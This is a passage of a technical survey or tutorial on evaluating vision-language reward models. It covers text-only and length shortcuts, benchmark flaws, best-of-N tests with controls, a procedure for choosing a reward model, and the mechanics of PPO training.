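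$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{main}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{main}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ are the two models' Bradley-Terry losses on the pair. Suppose the main model gives the preferred answer an 80% chance of winning, for a loss of 0.22. If the twin gives it 95%, the twin's loss is 0.05 and the weight is 0.19. If the twin gives it 40%, the twin's loss is 0.92 and the weight is 0.80, so the pair counts more than four times as much.

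The weight depends on the ratio of the two models' losses, so a hard pair doesn't necessarily get a high weight. If a wrong label gives both models the same high loss, the pair gets a weight of 0.5, as does a pair on which both have the same low loss. Developers discard the twin after training, so it adds no computation to scoring.

Reweighting raised average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5% but lowered it on familiar ones from 91.4% to 90.2%. Smaller versions with 2 and 4 billion parameters gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on unfamiliar data. Giving the model a more detailed view of each image helped much less, as raising the maximum number of image tiles from 6 to 12 barely reduced the reliance on text.

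The researchers also used each reward model to select the best of 64 answers from InternVL2-8B, and GPT-4o graded the selected answers. In each table cell, the first number is for ordinary training and the second is for reweighted training.

| Reward model trained on | MM-Vet (general ability) | LLaVA-Bench (helpfulness) | MMHal-V (hallucination) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
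| VLFeedback | 49.0 → 50.2 | 80.5 → 84.7 | 3.70 → 3.74 |
| POVID | 46.7 → 47.3 | 69.6 → 73.8 | 3.43 → 3.71 |
| RLHF-V | 39.9 → 44.5 | 73.1 → 79.6 | 3.55 → 3.61 |

Higher is better in every column, and reweighting helped in all nine comparisons. Without reweighting, the answers the RLHF-V model chose scored 3.5 points lower on MM-Vet than answers taken without selection, even though the model was 87% accurate on its own test pairs. GPT-4o's grades are weaker evidence than the accuracy on unfamiliar human and AI labels, because GPT-4o has its own style preferences.

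### Length and style

A reward model can also learn a shortcut from who wrote the answers. Li, Fan and colleagues, who train small scoring layers ("heads") on top of a frozen Qwen3-VL, used people's captions as the preferred answers and a model's captions of the same images as the rejected ones. The resulting head scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below guessing. When choosing among a model's captions, it picked the more hallucinated ones in every test. People and models write differently, and the head had apparently learned to recognize that difference instead of judging accuracy.

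For their main heads, they avoid this problem by changing a detail within one caption, so both versions share an author and a style. In two thirds of their pairs, the captions are also the same length. In the rest, the rejected caption is usually shorter, so rejected captions are about 5% shorter overall. These pairs only partly determine how length affects the score, and heads trained on different versions of Qwen3-VL learned opposite length preferences.

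Li, Wei and colleagues controlled for length more carefully when they built VL-RewardBench. They paired answers to reasoning questions only if their word counts differed by less than 10%, and across the whole benchmark the preferred answer is about as likely to be shorter as longer. A reward model therefore gains little on this benchmark by always preferring the longer answer.

### The safety column of Multimodal RewardBench

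The heads' opposite preferences led to very different scores on the part of Multimodal RewardBench labeled safety and bias. The head on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 99.8%, while the head on the 8-billion-parameter version, trained by the same recipe, scored 18.7%. Li, Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to answer length. In shorter training runs with eight random seeds, the correlation between score and answer length was −0.57 at 2 billion parameters and +0.44 at 8 billion. Accuracy on the safety and bias part in those runs was 96.7% and 56.9% respectively, with little variation between seeds.

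The bias scores can be unreliable because the test pairs are so alike. Yasunaga and colleagues built the pairs from photos of people and questions such as "Is this a wealthy person or a poor person?" The preferred answer is always "unclear", and the rejected answer is a guess, such as "Poor." A reward model that favors the word "unclear" will get nearly every pair right, even if it can't recognize bias.

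Length is probably not the full explanation. The head that favored short answers scored almost 100%, but a simple preference for short answers would wrongly choose "Poor" over "Unclear" in that example. Whatever the cause, the column's 508 pairs repeatedly test much the same decision. The usual standard error, about two points, assumes the pairs are independent, so it makes the score look more reliable than it is.

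Because the public version omits the hateful memes, its safety scores measure only whether a model prefers the answer "unclear" to a guess about a person. They don't show whether the model would penalize instructions for making a weapon or an answer that reveals private information.

The column also distorts overall results because it makes up 11% of the public pairs. Raising accuracy on it from 18.7% to 99.8% adds 8.7 points to overall accuracy. With the column included, the 2-billion-parameter head beats the 8-billion-parameter one by 70.8% to 65.9%. When Li, Fan and colleagues leave out this column and the short visual questions, the larger head leads by 65.8% to 60.2% on the remaining five categories.

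Published safety scores for the same model can differ widely. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues measured 91.3% for Skywork-VL Reward, while *Learning What Matters* reports 62.0%. The large safety gaps in the earlier comparison of reward model designs come from the same column, so they are weak evidence that one design is safer than another. A simple check would be to ask about something visible, such as whether the person is wearing a hat, and see whether "unclear" still gets the higher score.

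### Accuracy by type of question

Two reward models with the same average can have very different weaknesses. The table shows accuracy on the three parts of VL-RewardBench. The first three rows come from *Learning What Matters*. The last two come from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues and include their own model, DT2IT-MRM.

| Model | General (181 pairs) | Hallucination (749) | Reasoning (317) |
|---|---|---|---|
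| IXC-2.5-Reward | 80.1 | 65.3 | 60.3 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 65.8 | 79.8 | 60.9 |
| MM-RLHF reward model | 45.0 | 50.5 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.5 | 71.8 | 76.7 |
| DT2IT-MRM | 63.0 | 91.3 | 76.7 |

IXC-2.5-Reward leads Skywork-VL Reward on general questions by only 26 pairs, but that is about three standard errors. On reasoning, the two are practically equal, and both are far behind GPT-5.2 and DT2IT-MRM.

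Scores are comparable within a column but not across a row, because only the general and hallucination parts had their easy pairs filtered out. A model can therefore score lower on general questions than on reasoning without being worse at them in ordinary use.

Changing only the training data can change these strengths. Li, Fan and colleagues trained two heads on different kinds of altered captions, grouped by how clearly CLIP detected the change. The heads scored nearly the same across five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, at 59.7% and 60.3%. But on VL-RewardBench, one scored 72.0% on hallucination and 63.4% on reasoning, while the other scored 78.4% and 56.8%.

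Some apparent strengths come from test pairs that were also in the training data. Li, Fan and colleagues found that 326 of VL-RewardBench's 1,247 public pairs overlap with RLAIF-V. Models they fine-tuned on RLAIF-V scored 80% on those pairs, compared with 60–64% for models not trained on it. That lead disappeared on the other 921 pairs. Overlap can't explain every high score, since Zhang, Zhao and colleagues removed overlapping samples before training DT2IT-MRM, which still scored 91.3% on hallucination.

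Multimodal RewardBench divides its questions more finely. These results come from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues:

| Category | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | IXC-2.5-Reward | Skywork-VL Reward | DT2IT-MRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General correctness | 62.6 | 60.7 | 60.7 | 67.9 | 79.5 |
| General preference | 69.0 | 57.5 | 64.2 | 68.5 | 71.6 |
| Knowledge | 72.0 | 77.5 | 56.8 | 67.0 | 75.7 |
| Mathematics | 67.6 | 78.2 | 63.0 | 70.6 | 87.0 |
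| Coding | 62.1 | 62.5 | 50.5 | 62.0 | 52.6 |
| Safety (bias pairs only) | 74.8 | 99.8 | 89.9 | 91.3 | 93.7 |
| Short visual questions | 87.2 | 85.9 | 81.1 | 85.3 | 89.1 |

General preference, where correctness doesn't decide the winner, is hard for all the models, and none scored above 72% in these tests. GPT-5.2 scored 11 points lower than GPT-4o in this category but 11 points higher in mathematics, so being better at solving problems evidently doesn't make a judge better at predicting what people like.

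Coding is the other common weakness. Several scoring models are close to 50%, and the best result, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is 71.3%. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attribute their own model's low score to a lack of coding pairs in its training data. The dataset behind *Learning What Matters* has the same gap. Coding accounts for about 0.1% of its labels for the skills a question requires, and the model trained on it scored 45.2%.

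The test pairs may add to the difficulty. In about half of them, the preferred answer is the original LaTeX source of an equation or table, and the rejected answer is a model's attempt to reproduce it. A reward model that has learned to score model-written text higher could choose the wrong answer. Adding coding pairs to the training data and testing again would help separate the two explanations.

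Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found that R1-Reward's evaluation had always placed the preferred answer first, so a judge that favored the first answer would have scored well. This weakens the evidence from its 79.6% on coding, reported earlier, that training could solve the problem. In the group's own test, R1-Reward's overall accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench fell from 82.2% to 53.0%. The lower figure may understate its judgment, because the model often repeated itself endlessly and gave no readable verdict.

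BaseReward's reported results on VL-RewardBench are inconsistent. Its accuracies on the benchmark's three parts, weighted by the size of each part, give 86.1% overall rather than the reported 82.2%. Its developers haven't released the model, so other researchers can't determine which figures are right.

### Perception errors and reasoning errors

Li, Wei and colleagues labeled 895 of VL-RewardBench's general and hallucination pairs by type of mistake to find out what judges get wrong. In 531 pairs, an answer was wrong about whether an object was present. Another 184 involved recognition errors, such as misreading text or misidentifying a scene, and the rest mostly involved counting or attributes such as color.

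The judges did worse on perception pairs than on reasoning pairs. GPT-4o mini misjudged 67.9% of the pairs about whether an object was present, and Qwen2-VL-7B misjudged 80.9% of the recognition pairs, while the average error rate on reasoning was 41.8%. Increasing model size reduced errors more on perception than on reasoning. Going from 7 to 72 billion parameters cut Qwen2-VL's error rate on counting from 74.1% to 55.9%, while scaling up reduced reasoning errors by only 6 percentage points on average.

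Li, Wei and colleagues conclude that perception is the main bottleneck. But the comparison is biased because only the perception pairs were filtered to remove easy ones, and Qwen2-VL-7B was one of the filtering models. The Gemini models scored above 95% on randomly chosen pairs with the same mix of tasks.

Training can also reverse the order. DT2IT-MRM's error rate is 8.7% on hallucination and 23.3% on reasoning. The study still shows that some mistakes about what is in a picture mislead many judges, including much larger ones.

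Asking a judge several times does little to correct such mistakes. GPT-4o's accuracy, averaged over the three parts, rose from 60.3% with one judgment to 62.7% with a majority vote over seven. Qwen2-VL-72B lost 1.7 points and Molmo-72B lost 2.6 with five votes instead of one. Voting can't help on a pair that a judge gets wrong more often than right.

### Close calls

Pairwise accuracy gives the same credit for separating a good answer from a terrible one as for separating two good answers. MM-RLHF-RewardBench, the test set that Zhang, Yu and colleagues drew from their human rankings, has a stricter measure, Acc+, which is the share of prompts for which the reward model ranks every pair correctly.

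Acc+ counts a prompt as correct only if the reward model orders every pair of answers correctly. Suppose people rank three answers A, B and C from best to worst. A model that puts C above B but gets the other two pairs right has a pairwise accuracy of 67% on this prompt but an Acc+ of zero. Answers next to each other in a ranking tend to be the most similar, so Acc+ depends heavily on close comparisons. It also depends on the number of answers, because random scores put three answers in the right order one time in six, but four answers only one time in 24.

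| Model | Pairwise accuracy | Acc+ |
|---|---|---|
| BaseReward | 91.8 | 80.4 |
| DT2IT-MRM | 89.4 | 71.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.4 | 65.2 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 71.2 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 68.2 | 41.3 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 65.9 | 41.3 |

These figures, from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, are based on very little data. With 170 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 6.5 points in either direction at 75% accuracy. The true margin is larger, because pairs from the same prompt share answers and aren't independent. The published Acc+ values all match multiples of 1/46 after rounding, which implies that there were 46 prompts. With that many prompts, the margin for an Acc+ of 72% is 13 points, and BaseReward's nine-point lead over DT2IT-MRM is a difference of four prompts.

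Small differences in testing can therefore change the scores substantially. *Learning What Matters* reports 70.6% accuracy and 58.7% Acc+ for Skywork-VL Reward. That is only eight more correct pairs than in the table, but Acc+ is 17 points higher. Results for the set's five question types are even less certain, since each type has only 25 to 42 pairs.

GPT-5.2's errors are concentrated on certain prompts, perhaps because misjudging one answer can make it rank several pairs wrongly. There are 3.7 pairs per prompt on average, so if its errors were independent, it would rank every pair correctly on about $0.682^{3.7}$, or 24%, of prompts, but it does so on 41%.

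### Ties

People sometimes find two answers equally good, but none of the three main benchmarks includes ties. The Omni-Reward benchmark, which has 3,725 pairs, does include them. Jin and colleagues report that their scoring model's accuracy fell from 73.7% without the tied pairs to 65.4% with them. The best commercial judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 66.5% with ties. These averages cover nine tasks, including image, audio and video generation, so they are only a rough guide to how well the models judge answers about images.

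The eight-point drop is partly due to a harder test, since random guessing is right 33% of the time with three outcomes instead of 50% with two. Ties are also particularly difficult for scoring models, which almost never give two answers exactly the same score, so someone has to decide how small a difference counts as a tie. If a model never predicted a tie and stayed 73.7% accurate on the other pairs, its accuracy would fall to 65.4% once 11% of the pairs were ties.

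Ordinary training doesn't help much with this, because developers usually drop tied pairs or, as in MM-RLHF, replace them with pairs that have a clear winner. *Learning What Matters* describes a loss that can use them:

$$\ell = \begin{cases} \max(0,\; 0.3 - \delta) & \text{if one answer is preferred} \\ \delta^2 & \text{if the answers tie} \end{cases}$$

Here $\delta$ is the preferred answer's score minus the other's or, in a tie, the difference between the two scores. The loss pushes the scores at least 0.3 apart when there is a preference and pulls them together when there is none. It applies to the overall score and to scores for separate aspects of an answer, such as counting or geometry.

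AI judges found a tie in 44.7% of comparisons of how well answers recognized attributes and celebrities, but in only 17.4% for counting and 0.7% for geometry. But the final dataset includes only pairs for which three AI judges all chose the same overall winner as the original label. This filter removes many of the closest comparisons, so the model is still trained on few of them.

### Tests for the weak spots

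Developers can check for most of these problems with the reward model and a few hundred suitable pairs.

| Weak spot | Cause | How it shows | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only shortcuts | Preferred and rejected answers differ in wording | High accuracy on familiar data, low accuracy elsewhere | Remove the images, and test on a dataset made in another way |
| Length bias | Training pairs favor one length or leave its effect open | Scores rise or fall with length when quality is equal | Compare answers with padded or shortened copies |
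| Style bias | Better answers come from particular writers or models | The model prefers a familiar style despite errors | Use pairs written by a single model |
| Nearly identical test pairs | The same answer always wins | Scores close to 0% or 100% | Reword the winning answer, and add questions where it is wrong |
| Missing subjects | Training data has few pairs on a subject, such as coding | Accuracy near 50% on that subject | Report each subject separately, with its margin of error |
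| Overlap with the benchmark | Test pairs also appear in the training data | A lead that disappears on new pairs | Remove matching images and prompts, then test again |
| Position bias in generative judges | The judge favors the first or second answer | Verdicts change when the answers swap places | Judge every pair in both orders |
| Close calls | Similar answers, and few such pairs in training | Acc+ far below pairwise accuracy | Measure accuracy on answers ranked next to each other |
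| Ties | Developers drop or replace tied pairs | Clear score gaps between equally good answers | Include tied pairs, and choose the tie threshold on separate data |

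## Testing a reward model on the answers of the model it will train

Benchmarks test a reward model mostly on answers from models other than the one it will train. During reinforcement learning, it has to score answers from the model being trained (the policy), which resemble one another and contain that policy's typical mistakes. Developers can check how well it does this before training with best-of-N selection, in which the policy writes several answers to each question, the reward model picks one, and developers measure how good the picks are.

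Suppose a photo shows four boats, and a policy answers "How many boats are in the harbor?" 16 times. It answers "3" ten times, "4" four times and "5" twice. An answer picked at random is right 25% of the time, and a majority vote gives "3", which is wrong. The reward model is right if it gives its highest score to one of the correct answers.

The score of the picks means little without controls. A random pick shows what the policy achieves without selection. The greedy answer, which the policy writes at temperature zero, is often better than a random sample, so a useful selector should beat it too. Majority voting needs no reward model, and *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (2025) recommends it when reward models are noisy. The best answer in the pool, called the oracle, sets the upper limit. The share of the possible gain that a reward model achieves is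 then

$$g = \frac{a_{\text{picked}} - a_{\text{random}}}{a_{\text{oracle}} - a_{\text{random}}}$$

where each $a$ is an accuracy. The oracle can be misleading on multiple-choice questions. A policy that guesses among four options will include the right one in 99% of pools of 16, though it knows nothing.

The test takes little compute. With 500 prompts and 16 answers each, the reward model scores 8,000 answers, about 3% of the number scored in training LLaVA-RLHF. The test doesn't require updating the policy, and the same answers can be used to test every candidate reward model.

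### Evidence that benchmark accuracy predicts the picks

Li, Wei and colleagues tested whether VL-RewardBench predicts practical results. They sampled eight answers per question from two 7-billion-parameter policies on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions about images. Six generative judges then chose among the answers by comparing them in pairs. Judges that were more accurate on VL-RewardBench produced larger gains, with a correlation of 0.946 for one policy and 0.914 for the other. With GPT-4o as the judge, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5%.

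However, the correlation of 0.914 is based on only six judges, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.99. Some of the benchmark's reasoning pairs also come from MMMU-Pro. And a judge that can solve a question will recognize the right answer, so both measurements partly reflect how well the judge solves problems.

Hu and colleagues repeated the test for Multimodal RewardBench 2 with seven generative judges, which used knockout tournaments to pick from eight answers. The correlation exceeded 0.8 for every task and policy. Only one of the four tasks, reasoning about images, is close to ordinary question answering. GPT-4o's accuracy on that task rose from 32% to 45% when GPT-5 chose among its answers.

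The largest test used only text. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers from the same policy. The models' average accuracy on the benchmark correlated at 0.87 with their average best-of-16 results on seven sets of tasks. With so many models, the 95% interval is narrow, about 0.82 to 0.91.

### Reward models trained from edited captions

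Li, Fan and colleagues found no such relationship for their scoring heads, which sit on a frozen Qwen3-VL and are trained to prefer web captions to altered copies. A program makes the copies, usually by replacing words that describe color, number, size or position. In other pairs it reorders and drops sentences, attaches the end of another caption, or substitutes the caption of another picture. Building 22,000 pairs takes ten seconds on one processor core.

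The head is a linear map, like the one in LLaVA-RLHF, but its input is the average of the caption tokens' hidden states at a middle layer. Training updates only this map, which has 2,048 parameters in the 2-billion-parameter version. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss on batches of eight pairs and compares each original caption with all eight altered captions in the batch.

The edited copies are essential. If every rejected caption described another picture, the head could succeed by checking only whether the topic fits, and could give "two horses beside a red fence" and "two horses beside a blue fence" the same score. A model trained only on pairs whose rejected caption came from another picture reached 99% accuracy on pairs of that kind, but did worse than the untrained network on Multimodal RewardBench.

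An edited caption keeps the original's topic but changes a fact. Li, Fan and colleagues analyze an idealized case in which each edit turns a correct caption into an incorrect one, or the reverse. If 90% of the originals are correct, the loss is lowest when the correct version scores 2.2 higher than the incorrect one, the same difference as when 90% of labelers prefer one answer. Mistakes in the original web captions shrink this difference, but the correct version still scores higher as long as most originals are correct. Real edits don't always fit this case, because changing a color word in an incorrect caption seldom makes it correct.

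With the language model frozen, heads trained on 15,000 pairs of edited captions scored 57–58% on five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, compared with 54.4% for a head trained on the same number of RLAIF-V pairs. Fine-tuning the language model as well on the RLAIF-V pairs raised the score to 61.3%. Edited captions therefore worked better when only the head was trained, but this doesn't make them better training data in general.

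The choice of edits also affects what the head learns. The two heads described earlier, one trained on edits that CLIP detected and the other on edits it did not, nearly tied on Multimodal RewardBench but differed by 6.4 points on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs. That gap is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance in the test pairs, although each head was trained only once. The cause is less certain, because CLIP reads only 77 tokens and the captions average 150 words. In 43% of pairs, the edit came too late for CLIP to read. The undetected edits came from this group, so the heads may differ because of where the errors appeared in the caption rather than how visible they were.

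### Choosing among real answers

Li, Fan and colleagues then had their heads pick from 16 answers by Qwen3-VL policies with 2 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy in percent on 500 hard questions that Claude wrote about photos. The log-likelihood selector picks the answer to which an untrained 2-billion-parameter network assigns the highest probability.

| Selector | 2B policy | 8B policy |
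|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 67.2 | 64.8 |
| Greedy answer | 68.4 | 64.8 |
| Majority vote | 73.6 | 66.8 |
| Log-likelihood | 71.4 | 76.0 |
| Head on the 2B network | 74.2 | 77.6 |
| Head on the 8B network | 76.2 | 74.0 |
| Oracle | 94.0 | 88.4 |

On average, 85% of the 8B policy's answers to a question agreed with one another, whether or not they were right, so voting added little. The 2B head achieved 54% of the possible gain with that policy. With the 2B policy, the results for the heads and the vote were too close to tell which was better. On two established question sets, MathVista and MMMU, voting beat the heads by 1.4 to 3.8 points. *Can MLLMs Reason in Multimodality?* (2025) likewise found that Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did worse than a majority vote when it judged its own answers.

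The log-likelihood selector gives the most reason to doubt that benchmark scores predict how well a selector picks among a policy's answers. It scores 56.9% on VL-RewardBench, 11 points below the 2B head, but the head was only 1.6 points better at picking answers from the 8B policy, a difference that could be due to chance.

For captions, the researchers used CHAIR, which compares the objects a caption mentions with a list of objects in the photo. The figures, where lower is better, are the percentage of chosen captions that mention at least one object not on the list, averaged over the two policies.

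| Selector | First set of photos | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 37.7 | 40.4 |
| Greedy caption | 36.0 | 38.2 |
| Head on the 8B network | 38.8 | 40.5 |
| Head retrained on the policies' own answers | 32.2 | 31.9 |
| The same, without pairs from the second set | – | 34.1 |
| Oracle | 7.8 | 7.5 |

The 8B head, trained on edited captions, did no better than chance at picking the most accurate of 16 captions, although it could detect the kind of errors it was trained on. When the researchers planted a single error in a copy of a caption, every scorer they tested rated the original higher at least 93% of the time. Picking from 16 captions is harder because each has its own content and mistakes.

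The retrained head learned from 3,462 pairs of the policies' own answers. Answers to questions were labeled right or wrong using answer keys, and captions using the CHAIR object list. The captions this head picked contained invented objects 5.1 points less often than the greedy captions did (95% interval, 3.1 to 7.1). Its accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 61.5%, down from 67.9% for the head it replaced.

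The 5.1-point gain probably overstates the improvement. The same object list supplied the training labels and the measurement, so the head could have learned the list's biases, such as which objects it leaves out. CHAIR also ignores wrong colors and positions, and it doesn't penalize a caption for saying less. The training pairs also came from the same pools of answers as the test. On the second set of photos, the gain over greedy captions was 6.3 points with training pairs from that set and 4.1 points without them. The 4.1-point gain is the fairer estimate for new photos, though it still depends on CHAIR.

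### Where the findings conflict

The studies used different types of judge. The two positive results on images came from general-purpose models that can work out an answer, while a linear head can only use what one layer of a frozen network already represents. But this difference can't be the whole explanation, because Malik and colleagues found a strong correlation across more than a hundred text reward models, including many scoring models.

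The range of quality probably matters more. The judges that Li, Wei and colleagues evaluated scored between 28% and 67% on VL-RewardBench, whereas the 2B and 8B heads are only about a point apart. If the relationship is linear and its scatter stays the same, narrowing the spread of benchmark scores to a fraction $u$ of its former size changes a correlation $r$ to

$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

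A correlation of 0.93 falls to 0.25 when the spread of the judges' scores shrinks to a tenth. A benchmark can therefore separate good judges from bad ones and still fail to rank the good ones. *R-Align* (2026) reports a similar case for text, with generative judges that were between 73% and 76% accurate. Their accuracy correlated at only 0.37 with the quality of the policies trained against them. A stricter score that also checked the judges' reasons correlated at 0.95.

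A narrow range does not explain the results for the log-likelihood selector or the retrained head, since both differ from the caption-trained heads by more than six points on VL-RewardBench. For these two, the task and the source of the answers matter. The positive studies with text answers used tasks where a program could check most results, and a judge that is good at solving problems does well on both the benchmark and the test. None of these studies measured invented objects in long captions. On that task, the head trained on the policies' own mistakes did best, while the benchmark contains other models' mistakes.

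Answers from a single model can also be harder to tell apart. On the three image-making tasks of Multimodal RewardBench 2, the leading judges were 4 to 13 percentage points less accurate when both outputs came from the same model. The reasoning task showed no consistent gap, so the effect may be smaller for text answers.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) directly measured the effect of the training pairs. They worked with text and used a strong reward model in place of human labelers, varying the share of prompts whose training pairs came from the policy. The figures are pairwise accuracy in percent.

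| Prompts with the policy's own pairs | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| 50% | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 75% | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 100% | 66.0 | 63.0 |

A reward model trained only on other models' answers did best on the usual test but worst on the answers it would have to score. Models trained on the mixed sets kept most of both abilities. This suggests that the retrained head's lower benchmark score was avoidable, and a result from a 4-billion-parameter version supports that. Li, Fan and colleagues started from the caption-trained head and continued training on the policies' own answers, which raised its VL-RewardBench score from 68.0% to 69.0%.

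The evidence supports using benchmarks to reject weak reward models, but a lead of a few points is a poor reason to choose one over another, especially for captions and other open-ended answers.

### What best-of-N leaves out

A reward model can look ideal in a best-of-N test and still train a policy slowly, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. Razin and colleagues show that even a perfectly accurate reward model trains a policy slowly if it gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to produce.

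Malik and colleagues trained the same text policy against 17 reward models. Reward models that scored between 49.8% and 68.5% on the team's benchmark produced similarly good policies, provided they came from the same model lineage as the policy and had been trained on similar prompts. When either condition was not met, the trained policy was much worse, even with some of the highest-scoring reward models. Best-of-N sampling also optimizes only mildly against the reward model, so it can miss errors that a policy learns to exploit during longer training.

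### A procedure for choosing a reward model

1. **Shortlist with benchmarks.** Reject candidates that are far behind on the relevant categories, and treat those within a few points of each other as tied.

2. **Sample from the actual policy.** Use prompts like those planned for training, but keep them out of the reward model's data. Sixteen answers per prompt, at the temperature planned for training, are a reasonable start, because each additional answer brings a smaller gain, as *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes. To see the effect of smaller pools, draw random subsets instead of sampling again. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) does this for image generation, with 200 random subsets of 50 stored images for each pool size.

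3. **Run the controls.** Compare the picks with a random pick, the greedy answer and the oracle, and add a majority vote if answers are short enough to match. Include log-likelihood and the shortest answer as free selectors. If one of them does as well as the reward model, the reward model has added nothing on that task. Report separately the prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong, since no selector can change those results. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) excludes them, and even so its reward models improved only modestly on a majority vote.

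4. **Use enough prompts.** Let $d$ be the share of prompts on which exactly one of two selectors picks a good answer, and $\delta$ the difference in accuracy worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level, the number of prompts needed is about

$$n \approx \frac{7.8\,d}{\delta^2}$$

The intervals in the caption experiment imply that $d$ was about 0.2. At that value, detecting a five-point difference takes about 600 prompts, and detecting a three-point difference takes about 1,700. Each kind of task needs a separate test, because a gain on questions may hide a loss on captions.

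5. **Have people check open-ended answers.** Show labelers the reward model's pick and a random pick from the same pool, in random order and without saying which is which. About 800 comparisons are enough to distinguish a 55% win rate from an even split. If a program supplied the training labels, this check should use people or a different program.

6. **Collect fresh comparisons when the picks fail.** If the oracle is far above a random pick but the reward model isn't, the policy is writing good answers that the reward model can't recognize. Labelers should then compare pairs from those pools, and developers should mix the new pairs with the old ones and test again on new prompts. If the oracle is also low, the policy rarely writes a good answer, and better demonstrations will probably help more. Repeat the test after each substantial round of training, because the policy's answers will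 have changed.

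## Training the vision-language model against the score

Best-of-N selection leaves the policy unchanged, while reinforcement learning adjusts its weights so that it writes high-scoring answers without any selection. InstructGPT and LLaVA-RLHF both used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm from 2017. The goal is the highest possible average score, after a deduction for departing from the starting model:

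$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \right]$$

$\theta$ is the policy's weights, $D$ is the set of training prompts, $x$ is a prompt with its image, and $y$ is an answer that the policy $\pi_\theta$ writes. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and answers, $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The logarithm is positive when the policy is more likely than the starting model to write $y$. Its average is the KL divergence, which measures how much the two models differ. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that difference.

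### One step of PPO

Each step begins with a batch of prompts, 512 of them in both projects. The policy writes an answer to each prompt, and the reward model outputs one score for each finished answer. PPO credits this score to the last token but charges the KL penalty at every token. In an answer of $T$ tokens, token $t$ therefore has the reward

$$r_t = -\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})} + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t=T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

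where $y_t$ is the token and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. Suppose the starting model gave the word "red" a probability of 0.3 at some point in an answer, and the policy now gives it 0.6. The logarithm of the ratio is 0.69, so with $\beta = 0.1$, writing "red" costs 0.07 points of reward. A word that the policy has become less likely to write earns a small bonus instead.

The score alone is a poor guide to what should change, because a score of 1 may be excellent for one prompt and ordinary for another. PPO therefore trains another network, the value model, which takes the prompt and the answer so far and predicts the total reward still to come. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better things went than the value model predicted:

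$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} (\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\big(r_k + \gamma V_{k+1} - V_k\big)$$

$V_k$ is the prediction just before token $k$, and $V_{T+1}$ is zero because the answer has ended. When the discount $\gamma$ is below 1, later rewards count for less. The setting $\lambda$, also between 0 and 1, controls how much the advantage depends on the value model's later predictions, and it depends on them most when $\lambda$ is 0.

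Finally, PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. It does this by maximizing the following quantity, averaged over all tokens:

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy generated the answer, and the clip function keeps that ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. InstructGPT used $\varepsilon = 0.2$. If a token had a probability of 0.30 and a positive advantage, raising the probability above 0.36 does not increase the objective further. If the advantage is negative, the same is true of lowering the probability below 0.24.

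PPO needs clipping because it makes several updates from one batch. Ouyang and colleagues split their 512 answers into eight parts and updated the policy after each, so the policy had changed before training reached the last part. Clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy, while the KL penalty limits the policy's total drift from the starting model.

### How one score reaches every token

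Sun and colleagues set both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 1 for LLaVA-RLHF. The sum then adds and subtracts each later prediction once, so they all cancel:

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k - V_t$$

Without the KL penalty, this is the final score minus the prediction just before the token. The photo of the dog on a beach shows no water. Suppose the policy writes three sentences about it and the reward model scores the answer 1.0. In the table, each sentence is a single step and $\gamma$ is 1.

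| Sentence | Prediction before it | Advantage with $\lambda = 1$ | Advantage with $\lambda = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A brown dog lies under a yellow umbrella. | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| It is close to the water. | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| There are people in the background. | −0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The second sentence is false, and the value model's prediction falls from 0.5 to −0.3 after it. But with $\lambda = 1$, the sentence still has an advantage of 0.5, because the answer scored higher than the value model had predicted before that sentence. PPO can therefore reinforce a false sentence in a high-scoring answer.

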